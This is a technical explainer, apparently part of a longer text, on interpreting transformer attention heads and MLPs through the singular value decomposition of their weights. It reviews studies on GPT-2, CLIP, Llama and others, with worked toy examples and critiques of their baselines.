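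Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and three tokens have the rows $(1, 0.1)$ for "fire", $(-1, 0.1)$ for "ice" and $(0.1, 1)$ for "dog" in $W_U$. The output direction $u_1 = (1, 0)$ gives them scores of 1, −1 and 0.1, so "fire" ranks first and "ice" last. Replacing $u_1$ and $v_1$ with $-u_1$ and $-v_1$ leaves the term $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$ unchanged but reverses the ranking. The order is therefore arbitrary up to reversal, and we have to read both ends of the list.

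### The 2022 study of GPT-2

In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black, then at the AI company Conjecture, read singular vectors from the weights of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 attention heads. In one late head, the second singular direction corresponded to words about writing, and later directions corresponded to words about recordings, newspapers and social media. Another late head had a direction with words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. Some heads gave only punctuation or no pattern. A head's first direction usually corresponded to the most common or the rarest tokens.

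These OV results are individual examples. Labelling 50 directions in every head would have meant reading 19,200 lists of top tokens, which would have taken about 100 hours, so Millidge and Black counted interpretable directions only in the MLPs. They labelled the first 40 directions of each layer's MLP input matrix by hand, 960 in total, in about six hours. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. The share of interpretable directions rose with depth.

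They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2, and used a second prompt to check each label. About 40–50% of directions passed in early layers and 80–90% in late ones. Human labellers usually rejected the first direction and accepted the middle ones most often, whereas GPT-3 passed 70–80% at every position. This difference may be partly due to an example in GPT-3's instructions that labelled a list of common words and punctuation marks as prepositions, although only 5 of its 15 entries were. A model that has seen this example may well accept the lists of common words that the human labellers rejected.

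As a control, Millidge and Black applied the method to random Gaussian matrices and saw no themes in the lists. This was a suitable control because the singular vectors of such matrices are random directions, but they judged the lists by eye. They also suspected that GPT-3 identified themes too often, and they give no figure for how often it identified one in random lists. Without that figure, a pass rate of 80% is hard to interpret.

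A stricter control would use random directions within a head's own output space. If a head writes only to 64 dimensions that mostly distinguish words about the media, almost any direction in that space might produce a list of such words. The lists would then reflect the head's output space, but they wouldn't show that the SVD had found the directions the head uses.

One commenter compared the results to latent semantic analysis, an old search technique that applies the SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document. That technique also produces readable themes, even though the table performs no computation, so readable directions in a language model may reflect little more than which words tend to occur together. Brown, who had studied the singular vectors of image-recognition networks, also found the top direction harder to interpret than the rest. In one network, the top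 direction tended to respond to a texture like fur or hair, which many image classes share.

The method failed on QK matrices. Millidge and Black suggest that attention often depends on syntax, or on matching tokens regardless of meaning, and that such operations would not appear as a common theme in a list of tokens.

### When singular values are nearly equal

Another commenter pointed out that singular directions are not unique when their singular values are equal, a problem that also affects component scores. Two terms with the same singular value $\sigma$ add up to $\sigma(u_1 v_1^\top + u_2 v_2^\top)$, and rotating the $u$ pair and the $v$ pair by the same angle leaves the sum unchanged. In the toy example, let $u_2 = (0, 1)$, on which "dog" scores highest. A rotation by 45° gives an equally valid direction, $(0.71, 0.71)$, on which "fire" and "dog" both score 0.78. Someone reading those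 scores might conclude that the head had a direction for both fires and dogs.

Values that are merely close cause trouble too, because a small change in the weights can then rotate the vectors a long way. Compare

$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 9.9 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 9.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular vectors of the first matrix lie along the axes. Those of the second are rotated by 22.5°, although the largest change to any entry is 0.05. If the lower-right entry were 5 in both matrices, the same change would rotate the singular vectors by only about 0.6°.

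The commenter noticed that many singular values in Millidge and Black's plot looked almost identical. Millidge replied that the plot was misleading, that the values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and that he did not think any neighbours were close enough to cause the problem. This is only partly reassuring, because if the largest value is near 10, as the commenter read it from the plot, neighbouring values differ by about 4% on average. Changing the wrong entries by about 2% of theeighbouring values' size would then rotate the two corresponding singular vectors by 22.5°. One could test for this by adding a little noise to the weights and reading the lists again. A theme that recurs across several neighbouring directions is safer than one that appears in a single list.

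Copying and matching are the worst cases for this method. A head that copied everything in a 64-dimensional space equally well would have 64 equal singular values, as would a QK matrix that matched all tokens in one equally well. Eigenvalue scores suit such heads, but their individual singular vectors may mean nothing. This could also partly explain why the method failed on QK matrices.

### Whether the vocabulary is the right dictionary

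*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed translating all of a transformer's weights into the vocabulary, though without the SVD. Translating an OV matrix this way gives essentially the OV circuit. The paper worked mostly with GPT-2 medium.

The method translates vectors into token scores and back. To convert scores back into vectors, Dar and colleagues use the transpose of the embedding matrix instead of an exact inverse, because people read only the highest-scoring tokens, and with an exact inverse those tokens represent the vector poorly. However, the transpose can change the vector's direction. Suppose three tokens have the embeddings $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The vector $(1,0)$ has scores of 1, 0 and 1 with them. Adding up the embeddings with these weights gives $(2,1)$, which is about 27° from the original. In GPT-2, Millidge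 and Black turned singular vectors into their top tokens and back, and the result had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the original, an angle of 60°, so a short list of tokens can lose much of the information about a vector's direction.

Dar and colleagues also tested their translation without relying on people to interpret word lists. They compared two models of BERT, an older language model, trained from different random starting points, and found that each layer of one matched the same layer of the other. They also used the vocabulary to transfer what one model had learned about judging film reviews to another model without further training. In 30% of cases, the resulting classifier reached 70% accuracy. These results show that the translation preserves useful information, but they concern whole sets of weights, so they can't confirm the meaning of a single direction.

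To get single directions, Dar and colleagues split a head into pairs, each with one column of its value weights and one row of its output weights. But inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two sets of weights can change every pair without changing what the head computes. The SVD of the product of the two weight matrices avoids this ambiguity if the singular values are distinct.

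GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits, but in a model with two separate matrices, reading an input direction through $W_U$ or an output direction through $W_E$ could give the wrong words. Even the right matrix is exact for only one path, because $W_E$ describes the residual stream before any layer has written to it, and $W_U$ describes a direction's effect on the logits when no later layer reads it.

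Other layers read most directions in the middle of a network. An early direction might record that the previous token was a name, which no list of words would express. An unreadable list could therefore mean that the direction has no clear meaning, or just that the vocabulary describes it poorly. Readable lists become more common with depth, which fits both explanations.

### Singular values compared with random weights

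Random matrix theory offers a test that needs no reader. Take a large matrix with $m$ rows and $n \ge m$ columns, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The Marchenko–Pastur law states that nearly all its singular values lie between

$$s\sqrt{n}\,\big(1 - \sqrt{m/n}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad s\sqrt{n}\,\big(1 + \sqrt{m/n}\big).$$

In units of $s\sqrt{n}$, the singular values range from 0 to 2 for a square matrix and from 0.5 to 1.5 for one with four times as many columns as rows. Untrained weights follow this law, so singular values outside the range are a sign of training.

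Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, applied the test to BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. Query, key and value matrices had singular values well above the random range, and some MLP matrices had values both above and below it. To check whether these outliers were meaningful, they compared each input singular vector with the main directions in which the layer's inputs varied on real text. In one BERT matrix, the vectors with outlying singular values had overlaps above 0.5, compared with about 0.12 expected by chance. Vectors with singular values inside the random range overlapped much less.

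They then removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from every matrix of one type in Pythia. Removing the largest tenth always did a lot of damage, but in the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth hurt predictions more than removing a tenth from the middle. Removing the smallest values from BERT before training it on a question-answering task made little difference to its final accuracy, but removing them after training reduced accuracy sharply. Someone who reads only the first 30 or 50 directions of an MLP matrix may therefore miss some that matter, though it is possible to read all the directions in a head of size 64.

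The attention-output matrices mostly stayed within the random range, but they could still have meaningful output directions, as Millidge and Black's readable lists suggest. If $W_O$ were truly random, the lists should be meaningless, because all of a head's output directions lie in the space that $W_O$ writes to. However, random-looking singular values don't show that $W_O$ is random, because singular values don't determine singular vectors. Multiplying a random matrix by a rotation leaves its singular values unchanged and can point its output directions anywhere we like. Staats and colleagues also compared only the input side of each matrix with real activity, whereas the word lists come from the output side.

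The test also treats $W_V$ and $W_O$ separately, although a head's function determines only their product. We can estimate a rough baseline for the product by assuming random weights. In GPT-2 medium, each factor is 64 by 1,024, so its singular values would run from 0.75 to 1.25 in the units above. The 64 nonzero singular values of the product would then lie between about 0.56 and 1.56, and the largest would be at most 2.8 times the smallest. If the values Millidge described run from about 10 to 0.6, the largest is about 17 times the smallest, so training has made some of this head's directions much stronger than others.

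### Concepts in CLIP's heads

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, applied the SVD to CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. They studied the OV matrices in the last four of the 24 layers of its image network. Each layer has 16 heads of rank 64, so the four layers have 4,096 output directions in total. They named these directions using concepts from a large database, encoded by CLIP's own text network.

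They explained each direction as a weighted sum of a few concepts, which an algorithm picks one at a time. It scores a concept higher if it accounts for the part of the direction still unexplained, and also if it resembles those already picked. The concepts for one direction were "pink red", "red telephone" and other reds. Those for another were things in pairs, including "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards".

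Gentile and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. They measured how closely the weighted sum matched the original direction, and had a language model rate the coherence of each list from 1 to 5. Listing the nearest concepts gave coherent lists that matched the direction poorly, and longer lists barely helped. An algorithm without the preference for similar concepts matched the direction well but produced more disjointed lists. The new method came between the two. Token lists are also lists of nearest neighbours, so they too can be readable and still leave out most of a direction.

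The coherence ratings should be compared with ratings for random directions, because an algorithm that favors similar concepts would tend to produce a coherent list for any direction. The researchers also retrieved the images closest to each direction, and a vision-language model rated these images a good fit for the listed concepts. But CLIP places images near matching captions, so a random direction might also retrieve images that fit its nearest concepts.

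Gentile and colleagues report random baselines only for edits to the model. On a test where birds appear against misleading backgrounds, removing the directions whose concepts described backgrounds raised accuracy on the hardest group of images from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of random singular values lowered it to 45.1%. This is good evidence that the lists helped to find the relevant directions, but it doesn't show what a list for a random direction would look like.

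In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (ICML 2026), Xue and Andrzejak make a broader claim for the SVD, but for MLPs rather than attention heads. They divide the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models into "detector–effector units", in which one direction detects a pattern in the input and controls how much of another direction the unit writes. They also introduce a measure of how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction. They mainly compare their method with those that train a second model to interpret the first, and report that theirs is orders of magnitude more efficient.

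The speed is plausible because the SVD needs no training. But any matrix, even a random one, splits into perpendicular pairs like these, so finding such units doesn't show that they are meaningful. Whether they are depends on whether they are more readable, or contribute more to predictions, than random directions treated the same way.

### Whether the model uses the direction

A readable direction might never be active. For a head to write $u$, the residual stream at some position must contain $v$, and the head must attend to that position. The OV matrix doesn't determine whether either condition holds.

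Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, compared applying the SVD to the full attention-output matrix in Gemma-2-2B with cutting the matrix into blocks of columns and applying the SVD to each block. Using 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text, they scored each resulting direction by the share of a layer's output energy (its squared length) that lay along it, minus the share along a random direction. They report that the full-matrix SVD did much worse.

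That comparison is misleading, because it averages over directions. With the default block width there are four blocks and two directions from each, so both methods supply eight. The eight directions from the full matrix are perpendicular, so their shares can't add up to more than 1 and their average can't exceed 0.125. Directions from different blocks can overlap and count the same output several times. Manvi and Tajreen also report how much the block directions explain together, and for the full matrix we can multiply the average by eight:

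| Layer | Average share, full matrix | Average share, blocks | All eight together, full matrix | All eight together, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.192 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.097 | 0.346 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 12 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 0.055 | 0.146 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Taken together, the two sets capture almost the same amount. The strongest singular directions of these matrices are therefore very active on real text, far more than random ones. But a direction can have high energy without carrying information about the text. For example, a layer that added the same vector at every token would score highly here. The figures also cover only the top eight of each matrix's 2,048 directions, and many of the others could be inactive.

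Tracing connections between layers from the weights alone can mislead us, because two directions can each be active and still never occur together. Suppose an early component writes a direction only in legal documents, and a later component that reads almost the same direction responds only in computer code. The weights show a strong connection that the model never uses. A much weaker connection between two components that are active in every sentence could matter more.

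Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 framework, describes this problem in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*. He and his colleagues worked with transcoders, which are trained to imitate an MLP layer using features that are rarely active and easier to interpret. They hoped to trace circuits from the weights alone, but struggled because many features were strongly aligned but never active at the same time. Composition scores have the same weakness because they also measure only alignment.

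Even when a direction is active, its token list may not describe its effect. Manvi and Tajreen added output directions to the residual stream and compared the changes in the logits with the scores from $W_U$. For attention layers, the rank correlation was between 0.00 and 0.53 in the first six layers, between 0.33 and 0.49 in layers 18 to 24, and about 0.75 in the last layer. For MLPs, it was close to zero in the first six layers and about 0.91 in the last. Token lists therefore describe a direction's effect fairly well at the very end of the network, but poorly in many earlier layers. We expect a similar trend for random directions, because it depends mostly on how many layers follow, so the experiment tests the translation into tokens more than the SVD.

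A list for the output direction alone also can't distinguish copying from its opposite. Let $v$ be a direction that "fire" excites. The term $\sigma v v^\top$ raises the logit of "fire" when the head attends to "fire", and $-\sigma v v^\top$ lowers it. The SVD keeps $\sigma$ positive in both cases and puts the minus sign into one of the two vectors. Because the signs of both vectors can be flipped together without changing the term, both terms can produce the same output list, with "fire" at the top. Reading the input and output lists together, with their signs matched, solves this problem. To find out whether the effect matters in a particular sentence, we have to run the model and change the direction, as *Beyond Components* (2025) does.

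## Testing singular directions in running models

Recent studies have changed the singular directions of several matrices in running models and measured the effects. These matrices include $W_{QK}$, whose singular vectors Millidge and Black could not interpret from lists of tokens.

### An attention score as a sum over directions

Let the SVD of a head's QK matrix be $W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$. If we substitute this into the attention score and leave out the division by 8, we get

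$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(x_j \cdot v_k).$$

Each term multiplies the strength of a pair of directions by the component of the present token's vector along $u_k$ and the component of the source token's vector along $v_k$. The term is zero if either component is zero and positive if both are positive or both are negative, so each pair responds to two opposite kinds of match.

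Take a two-dimensional stream and a head with

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose singular directions are the two axes. Let the present token "to" have the vector $(0.2, 3)$, and let the source tokens "Mary" and "store" have $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$.

| Source token | First term | Second term | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 5 · 0.2 · 1 = 1 | 2 · 3 · 1 = 6 | 7 | 99.8% |
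| store | 5 · 0.2 · 1 = 1 | 2 · 3 · 0 = 0 | 1 | 0.2% |

The second direction supplies six sevenths of the score for "Mary", although it has the smaller singular value. It also accounts for all of the extra attention that "Mary" gets, because the first term adds 1 to both scores, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. "Mary" still gets 99.8% of the attention if we delete the first term, but each token gets 50% if we delete the second.

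The SVD is one of many exact ways to expand the attention score into a sum. The score is also the dot product of a query and a key, which is a sum of 64 products, one for each coordinate. Rotating the queries and keys together gives a different set of 64 products with the same total. Unlike most of these expansions, the SVD uses directions that are orthogonal in the residual stream on both the query and key sides. This is mathematically convenient, but we need experiments to find out whether a model's computation divides along these directions.

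### Which directions a task needs

*Beyond Components* tests singular directions in GPT-2 small on three tasks from earlier research. In the first, the model must choose the correct name from two. In the second, it must supply a pronoun, such as "he" after "So David is a really great friend, isn't". In the third, it must complete a later year, as in "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13", where any number above 14 is correct.

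The researchers applied the SVD to every head's QK and OV matrices and to both matrices of every MLP, with the biases folded in. They gave each direction a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the direction stays. They froze the weights and trained the masks on 1,000 or 2,000 prompts per task to keep both their sum and the KL divergence low. The KL divergence measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the original's and is zero when they are identical.

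Masking a direction in the OV and MLP matrices replaces its contribution with the one from a slightly altered prompt that has a different answer. In the QK matrices, masking deletes the term instead, because mixing two prompts there would put two incompatible sets of scores into one softmax.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 8.7% | 0.21 | 70% / 79% | 77% |
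| Later year | 4.8% | 0.23 | not applicable | 33% |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 75% / 77% | 86% |

The researchers report that these directions gave much lower KL divergence than either random directions or those with the largest singular values. This fits the result from "Talking Heads" that the strongest components of the inhibition heads did not carry the signal.

The masks keep a small percentage of the directions, but that is still a large number. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 directions under this scheme, roughly half of them in the MLPs, so the masks for the two-name task keep about 3,200. Accuracy on that task fell by nine points. Exact match appears to be the share of prompts on which the masked and full models give the same answer, and it was only 33% on the task of predicting years. The mismatches may be harmless when many years are correct, but exact match can't distinguish another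 valid year from a mistake.

The masks may also fit the task without revealing the mechanism. Training adjusts about 37,000 numbers on at most 2,000 prompts, and the prompts within a task are very similar. It favors whichever set of directions reproduces the answers with the lowest penalty. If two heads do the same job, the masks can keep one and drop the other, although the full model uses both. Heads with known roles in the two-name task got high mask values, so the masks are not arbitrary at the level of heads, but this is weaker evidence about single directions within a head.

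The researchers interpreted some of these directions in head 9.6, one of the heads that copy the correct name. The seventh direction of its QK matrix contributed an average of +3.5 to the scores of names and −4.4 to those of action words such as "gave". The 28th direction responded to names, often more strongly at the first mention. The first direction responded 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token of the text as to any other. These interpretations come from sentences with very few kinds of words, so a direction that separates "Mary" from "gave" in them might separate names from actions, nouns from verbs, or capitalized words from the rest.

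### Swapping the pronoun signal

The study's most direct intervention used OV directions in the pronoun task. Each direction adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. In head 10.9, the strongest direction raises the logits of "her" and "she". Its coefficient averaged −0.27 when the correct pronoun was "he" and +0.65 when it was "she".

The strongest direction in head 11.7 also promotes feminine words, and its singular value is more than twice as large. Someone reading the weights alone would probably have picked it first. But its coefficient was about 0.76 for both kinds of prompt, and its mask was almost zero. Masking replaces the direction's contribution with the one from a prompt of the other gender. The two contributions are nearly the same, so the direction can affect the logits even though its mask is almost zero. It seems to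 favor feminine words equally in both cases, so it can't help the model choose between "he" and "she".

The researchers then set each gender direction's coefficient to its average over prompts of the opposite gender, and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. They also tried scaling the change.

| Size of the change | "he" predictions that became "she" | "she" predictions that became "he" |
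|---|---|---|
| 1× | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2× | 100% | 67% |
| 5× | 100% | 100% |

The amplified swaps are weak evidence about how the model works. No layer follows the final residual stream, so a large enough multiple of any vector that raises "she" relative to "he" would flip the prediction, even if the model never used that vector. The swap at its natural size is more informative. It lowered the average preference for the correct pronoun from +2.5 to −1.1 logits on "he" prompts, but only from +2.8 to +1.0 on "she" prompts. The directions therefore contribute a substantial part of the gender signal but don't fully determine the pronoun.

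### How much rank real inputs use

Masks show what one task needs. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, use a measure that doesn't require training. They run a small set of inputs through the model and give each direction pair of the QK matrix the importance

$$I_k = \sigma_k \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x \cdot u_k)\; \mathrm{Var}(x \cdot v_k)} ,$$

where the variances are taken over the tokens of each input and then averaged. They keep the smallest set of directions whose importances add up to a chosen share of the total. The idea is the one in our example: if every source token has the same component along $v_k$, the term cancels in the softmax however large $\sigma_k$ is.

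However, the formula treats the two sides alike, while the softmax treats them differently. Suppose every present token had a component of 3 along the second direction in our example. Each would then attend much more to "Mary" than to "store", but the formula would give that direction an importance of zero because $\mathrm{Var}(x \cdot u_2)$ is zero. The measure can therefore undervalue directions that make every token attend to the same tokens, such as a direction for the first token of a text.

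Sanyal and colleagues tested the measure on seven models for language and vision. In RoBERTa-base, a language model they tested on questions about a passage, they dropped more than half of the average head's directions in the layers that the measure marked as redundant. The F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 100, fell by only 0.16. Across their tests, truncating the marked layers lowered F1 by at most 1.75 points, while truncating the same number of other layers in the same model lowered it by up to 50. So real inputs leave much of the rank unused in some layers, but not in all.

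The redundant layers also varied with the task. They were early or middle layers for judging sentiment, classifying images and generating text, but late layers for answering questions and for labelling every pixel of an image. The weights alone can't account for this, since the same matrix can have more or less rank in use depending on what reaches it. (Different tasks also used different models, so the task may not be the only cause.)

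The largest model was Llama-2-7B. When Sanyal and colleagues truncated four marked layers, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 5.47 to 5.58, and its accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from 45.3% to 44.7%. When they truncated four other layers instead, perplexity rose to 8.11 and accuracy fell to 40.9%.

RoPE makes the Llama results harder to interpret. The formulas for the replacement weights put queries and keys into the coordinates of the singular directions, so RoPE rotates pairs of these coordinates instead of the original ones. The change of coordinates cancels when the query and key are at the same position, but generally not at other distances, even if we keep every direction. Sanyal and colleagues call the method an approximation for RoPE models, but their bound on its error assumes that RoPE acts in the original coordinates. Some of the damage may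 therefore come from distorted position information rather than the reduced rank.

### Tracing the attention on a single prompt

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces the information in the directions that matter back to earlier parts of the model. The residual stream is a sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so each term in the expansion of a score splits further into one piece per component. For a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, the present token's vector combines the embedding with the outputs of 132 heads and 11 MLPs, 144 components in all. With 64 directions, that makes 144 × 64 = 9,216 pieces.

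Their method, ACC++, looks for the few pieces that caused a head to attend from one token to another:

1. Estimate how much each piece contributes to the attention weight. The method adds up the weight's sensitivity to the piece as the piece grows from nothing to its full size.
2. Remove the piece with the largest contribution and recompute the attention, including the softmax.
3. Repeat until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the "signals" behind the head's choice.
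4. Apply the same procedure to the earlier heads that wrote those signals.

The trace starts from the components that directly affect the logit of the answer. A parallel search removes pieces from the source tokens, and it has to consider all of these tokens because the softmax normalizes their scores together. The method needs only one ordinary run of the model and no altered prompt.

Franco and colleagues traced GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B on the same kinds of task as *Beyond Components*. They compared their method with an earlier version that approximated the softmax and chose components and directions separately. For the two-name task in Gemma, the average trace shrank from 688 components and 7,086 connections to 87 components and 215 connections. In GPT-2 small, it shrank from 205 components and 639 connections to 85 components and 154 connections. Most signals used a single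 singular direction.

The tracing procedure stops only when the attention has dropped, so the traces pass the test of lowering attention by construction. Passing it also doesn't show that the signals alone could produce the attention. The effect on the model's answers is a more independent test. Franco and colleagues report that removing signals often had a measurable effect on the two-name task, even though the altered residual stream had a cosine similarity of nearly 0.99 with the original.

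They also avoid needing a separate QK matrix for every distance. They apply an equivalent transformation to the token vectors instead of rotating inside the matrix, so one SVD per head covers all distances exactly. However, the same output from an earlier component can then fall along different singular directions at different positions, which makes it harder to give a direction one fixed meaning.

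### One task, several mechanisms

Because each prompt has its own trace, Franco and colleagues could compare prompts within the two-name task. In GPT-2 small, the traces fell into two groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia, they followed the wording of the sentence more closely.

The GPT-2 groups differed in the signals that one mover head, 9.9, received. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name, Kelly. Four earlier heads wrote a signal at "Kelly" that a language model labeled as marking the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 wrote the same signal at "to", and head 9.9 matched the two signals. When the answer was the first name, head 9.9 relied on more general signals about parallel or repeated structure.

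One set of masks is learned for the whole task, so it has to work for both kinds of prompt. It could keep directions from both mechanisms and make the two look like one.

The multilingual model mGPT gave similar results on English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task. The traces grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, so the languages shared components but not all of the signals. Languages with more similar syntax had more similar traces, with a correlation of 0.83 between syntactic distance and trace distance. But this is weak evidence for a general pattern, because four languages give only six pairs, and each language appears in three of them.

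The traces also stop at the MLPs. ACC++ can identify an MLP as the source of a signal, but not what caused the MLP to write that signal.

### Pairs of directions as gates

Franco and colleagues start from an attention choice and look for its causes. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, start from the directions and describe what each would respond to. They compare a pair $(u_k, v_k)$ to a lock and key, since it raises the attention score only if both tokens have matching components. The source token must also have a component along an input direction of the OV matrix. If these directions are $w_m$ with strengths $\omega_m$, the length of the vector that the head would write at full attention is

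$$\sqrt{\sum_m \omega_m^2\, (w_m \cdot x_j)^2} ,$$

because the output directions are at right angles.

The study covers ten models with up to 32 billion parameters, though most of the results shown are from Llama 3.2-1B. Cho and colleagues first measured how much each of 800 words changed the model's answers to 150 questions. Words with a larger effect, such as the names of famous people, tended to have larger components along the source-side directions $v_k$ and $w_m$. This correlation fits the idea that such words supply information to the words around them, but the test did not intervene on the directions.

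The intervention was on a head in layer 11. An automated method described the second direction pair of the head's QK matrix as matching words for festivals with words for months, holidays and seasonal events. The head attended from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween". Setting this pair's singular value to zero removed one of the head's 64 direction pairs and weakened that attention.

We already know from the expansion that removing a large positive term lowers the score. The intervention confirms that this pair contributed to the attention between these two words, but it doesn't test whether "festivals" is the right description. Testing the description would require trying many other words that should or should not activate the pair.

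Cho and colleagues warn against relying on the descriptions' high scores, because earlier studies found that automated interpretation also produces plausible descriptions of random features. The warning also applies to ACC++, where Franco and colleagues counted a signal as interpretable if a language model accepted its description more often for texts that strongly activated the signal than for random texts. By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Like the word lists read from the weights, these percentages should be compared with results for random directions.

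Two choices limit what we can learn about a whole head from the gates. Cho and colleagues interpreted only the three strongest directions of each matrix, but *Beyond Components* found a role for the 28th direction in a GPT-2 head. Cho and colleagues' formula also leaves out RoPE, which Llama models use. With RoPE, $u_k$ can interact with the $v$ of a different pair when the two tokens are at different positions.

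If the singular vectors described heads well, heads with similar vectors would attend in similar ways. Cho and colleagues found only a slight relation of this kind in Llama 3.2-1B. They suggest that heads in different layers may read representations that aren't aligned.

### Letting the data define the directions

In these studies, the weights determine which directions are available, and activations determine how much each one matters. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) use activations to define the directions too. For a chosen feature, they pair each query with two kinds of key, one that matches the query in that feature and one that doesn't, while keeping everything else the same on average. They average the matrix $qk^\top$ over each kind of pair, subtract one average from the other, and apply the SVD to the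 difference.

Suppose queries and keys have two coordinates. The first is 1 for animals and −1 for fruit, and the second is 1 for singular words and −1 for plural ones. To find the first feature, we pair each query with a key from the same category and one from the other category, and give both keys the same random second coordinate. The averages and their difference are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

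The result has rank 1, and its singular direction $(1, 0)$ is the feature we were looking for. If the residual stream has the same two coordinates and $W_{QK}$ is the identity, the two singular values of $W_{QK}$ are equal, so its SVD could just as well return $(0.71, 0.71)$, which mixes category and number. Using the data lets us separate these two features even though $W_{QK}$ acts on them in the same way.

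Lee and colleagues checked the method on small heads trained to match two hidden variables of known dimension. It recovered each variable's dimension when both variables fitted into the head's query space. When they didn't fit, the head stored them in superposition, using shared dimensions, and the method gave the wrong dimensions.

They then studied Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In one task, the model reads a list of items and must find those in a given category. In Llama, each of five categories gave a single direction, so the five directions span at most five dimensions of a head's 128-dimensional query space. The researchers took an item from the requested category and one from another category, and swapped their keys' coordinates in this subspace. Much of the attention moved to the other item, far more than when they used a random five-dimensional subspace, but some remained on the original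 item.

The other task was to recall which box held an object. The heads used the order in which the objects appeared, which took two or three dimensions, and the object's identity, which took nine or ten. Swapping either part moved some of the attention and swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The researchers tested the order subspace on objects they had not used to find it, so that result is not just a fit to particular words.

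Because the score is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues could also split each score into a part from order, a part from identity and a remainder that these two features don't explain. The split can depend on which feature one removes first, since their subspaces may overlap.

Random subspaces are an easy baseline to beat, because five random dimensions out of 128 contain on average only about 4% of the squared difference between two keys. A harder baseline would be to exchange the keys' components along the head's five most important singular directions. If this moved as much attention, the weights would already provide suitable directions, and data would be needed only to choose among them.

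There is strong evidence that activations are needed at least to choose which singular directions matter, since the largest singular values repeatedly failed to identify the directions a task depended on. Whether singular directions are the right units is less clear. Most signals in ACC++ use one direction, which suggests that they are. However, the method removes the largest pieces first and stops early, which would favor short lists in any set of directions. Rotating each head's queries and keys together gives another exact expansion into 64 terms, so one could repeat the tracing with those terms. If the signals then needed many more directions, there would be stronger evidence that the singular directions are special.

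These experiments also cover a narrow range of behavior. Two of the studies use the same short tasks about names, pronouns and years, and most of the detailed interventions used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Contrastive covariance works in larger models than the learned masks did, but it finds only features that a researcher has thought to contrast. Learned parameter decomposition, which trains its components instead of taking them from the SVD, does not require named features or perpendicular directions.

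## Decompositions built to avoid the limits of SVD

Singular directions are orthogonal, and a head of size 64 has at most 64 of them on each side. But according to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by storing them in overlapping directions, as long as only a few are active at a time. If a head works with such features, its SVD can't return all of them, and the directions it does return may be mixtures of features. Some researchers therefore learn the parts of a model's weights from data, and others train models whose weights are easier to decompose.

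### Three features in a plane

Suppose a head of size two copies three features, whose directions are unit vectors 120° apart:

$$f_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad f_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1/2 \\ \sqrt3/2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad f_3 = \begin{pmatrix} -1/2 \\ -\sqrt3/2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \sum_i f_i f_i^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each term $f_i f_i^\top$ detects one feature and writes it back. But the terms sum to 1.5 times the identity, so both singular values are 1.5 and any two perpendicular directions are equally valid singular vectors. No such pair contains more than one of the three features.

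Making the strengths unequal doesn't solve the problem. If we double the first term, the singular values become 2.5 and 1.5, and the singular directions become the two axes. The SVD now finds $f_1$, but its other direction is proportional to $f_2 - f_3$, a contrast between two features that the head handles separately.

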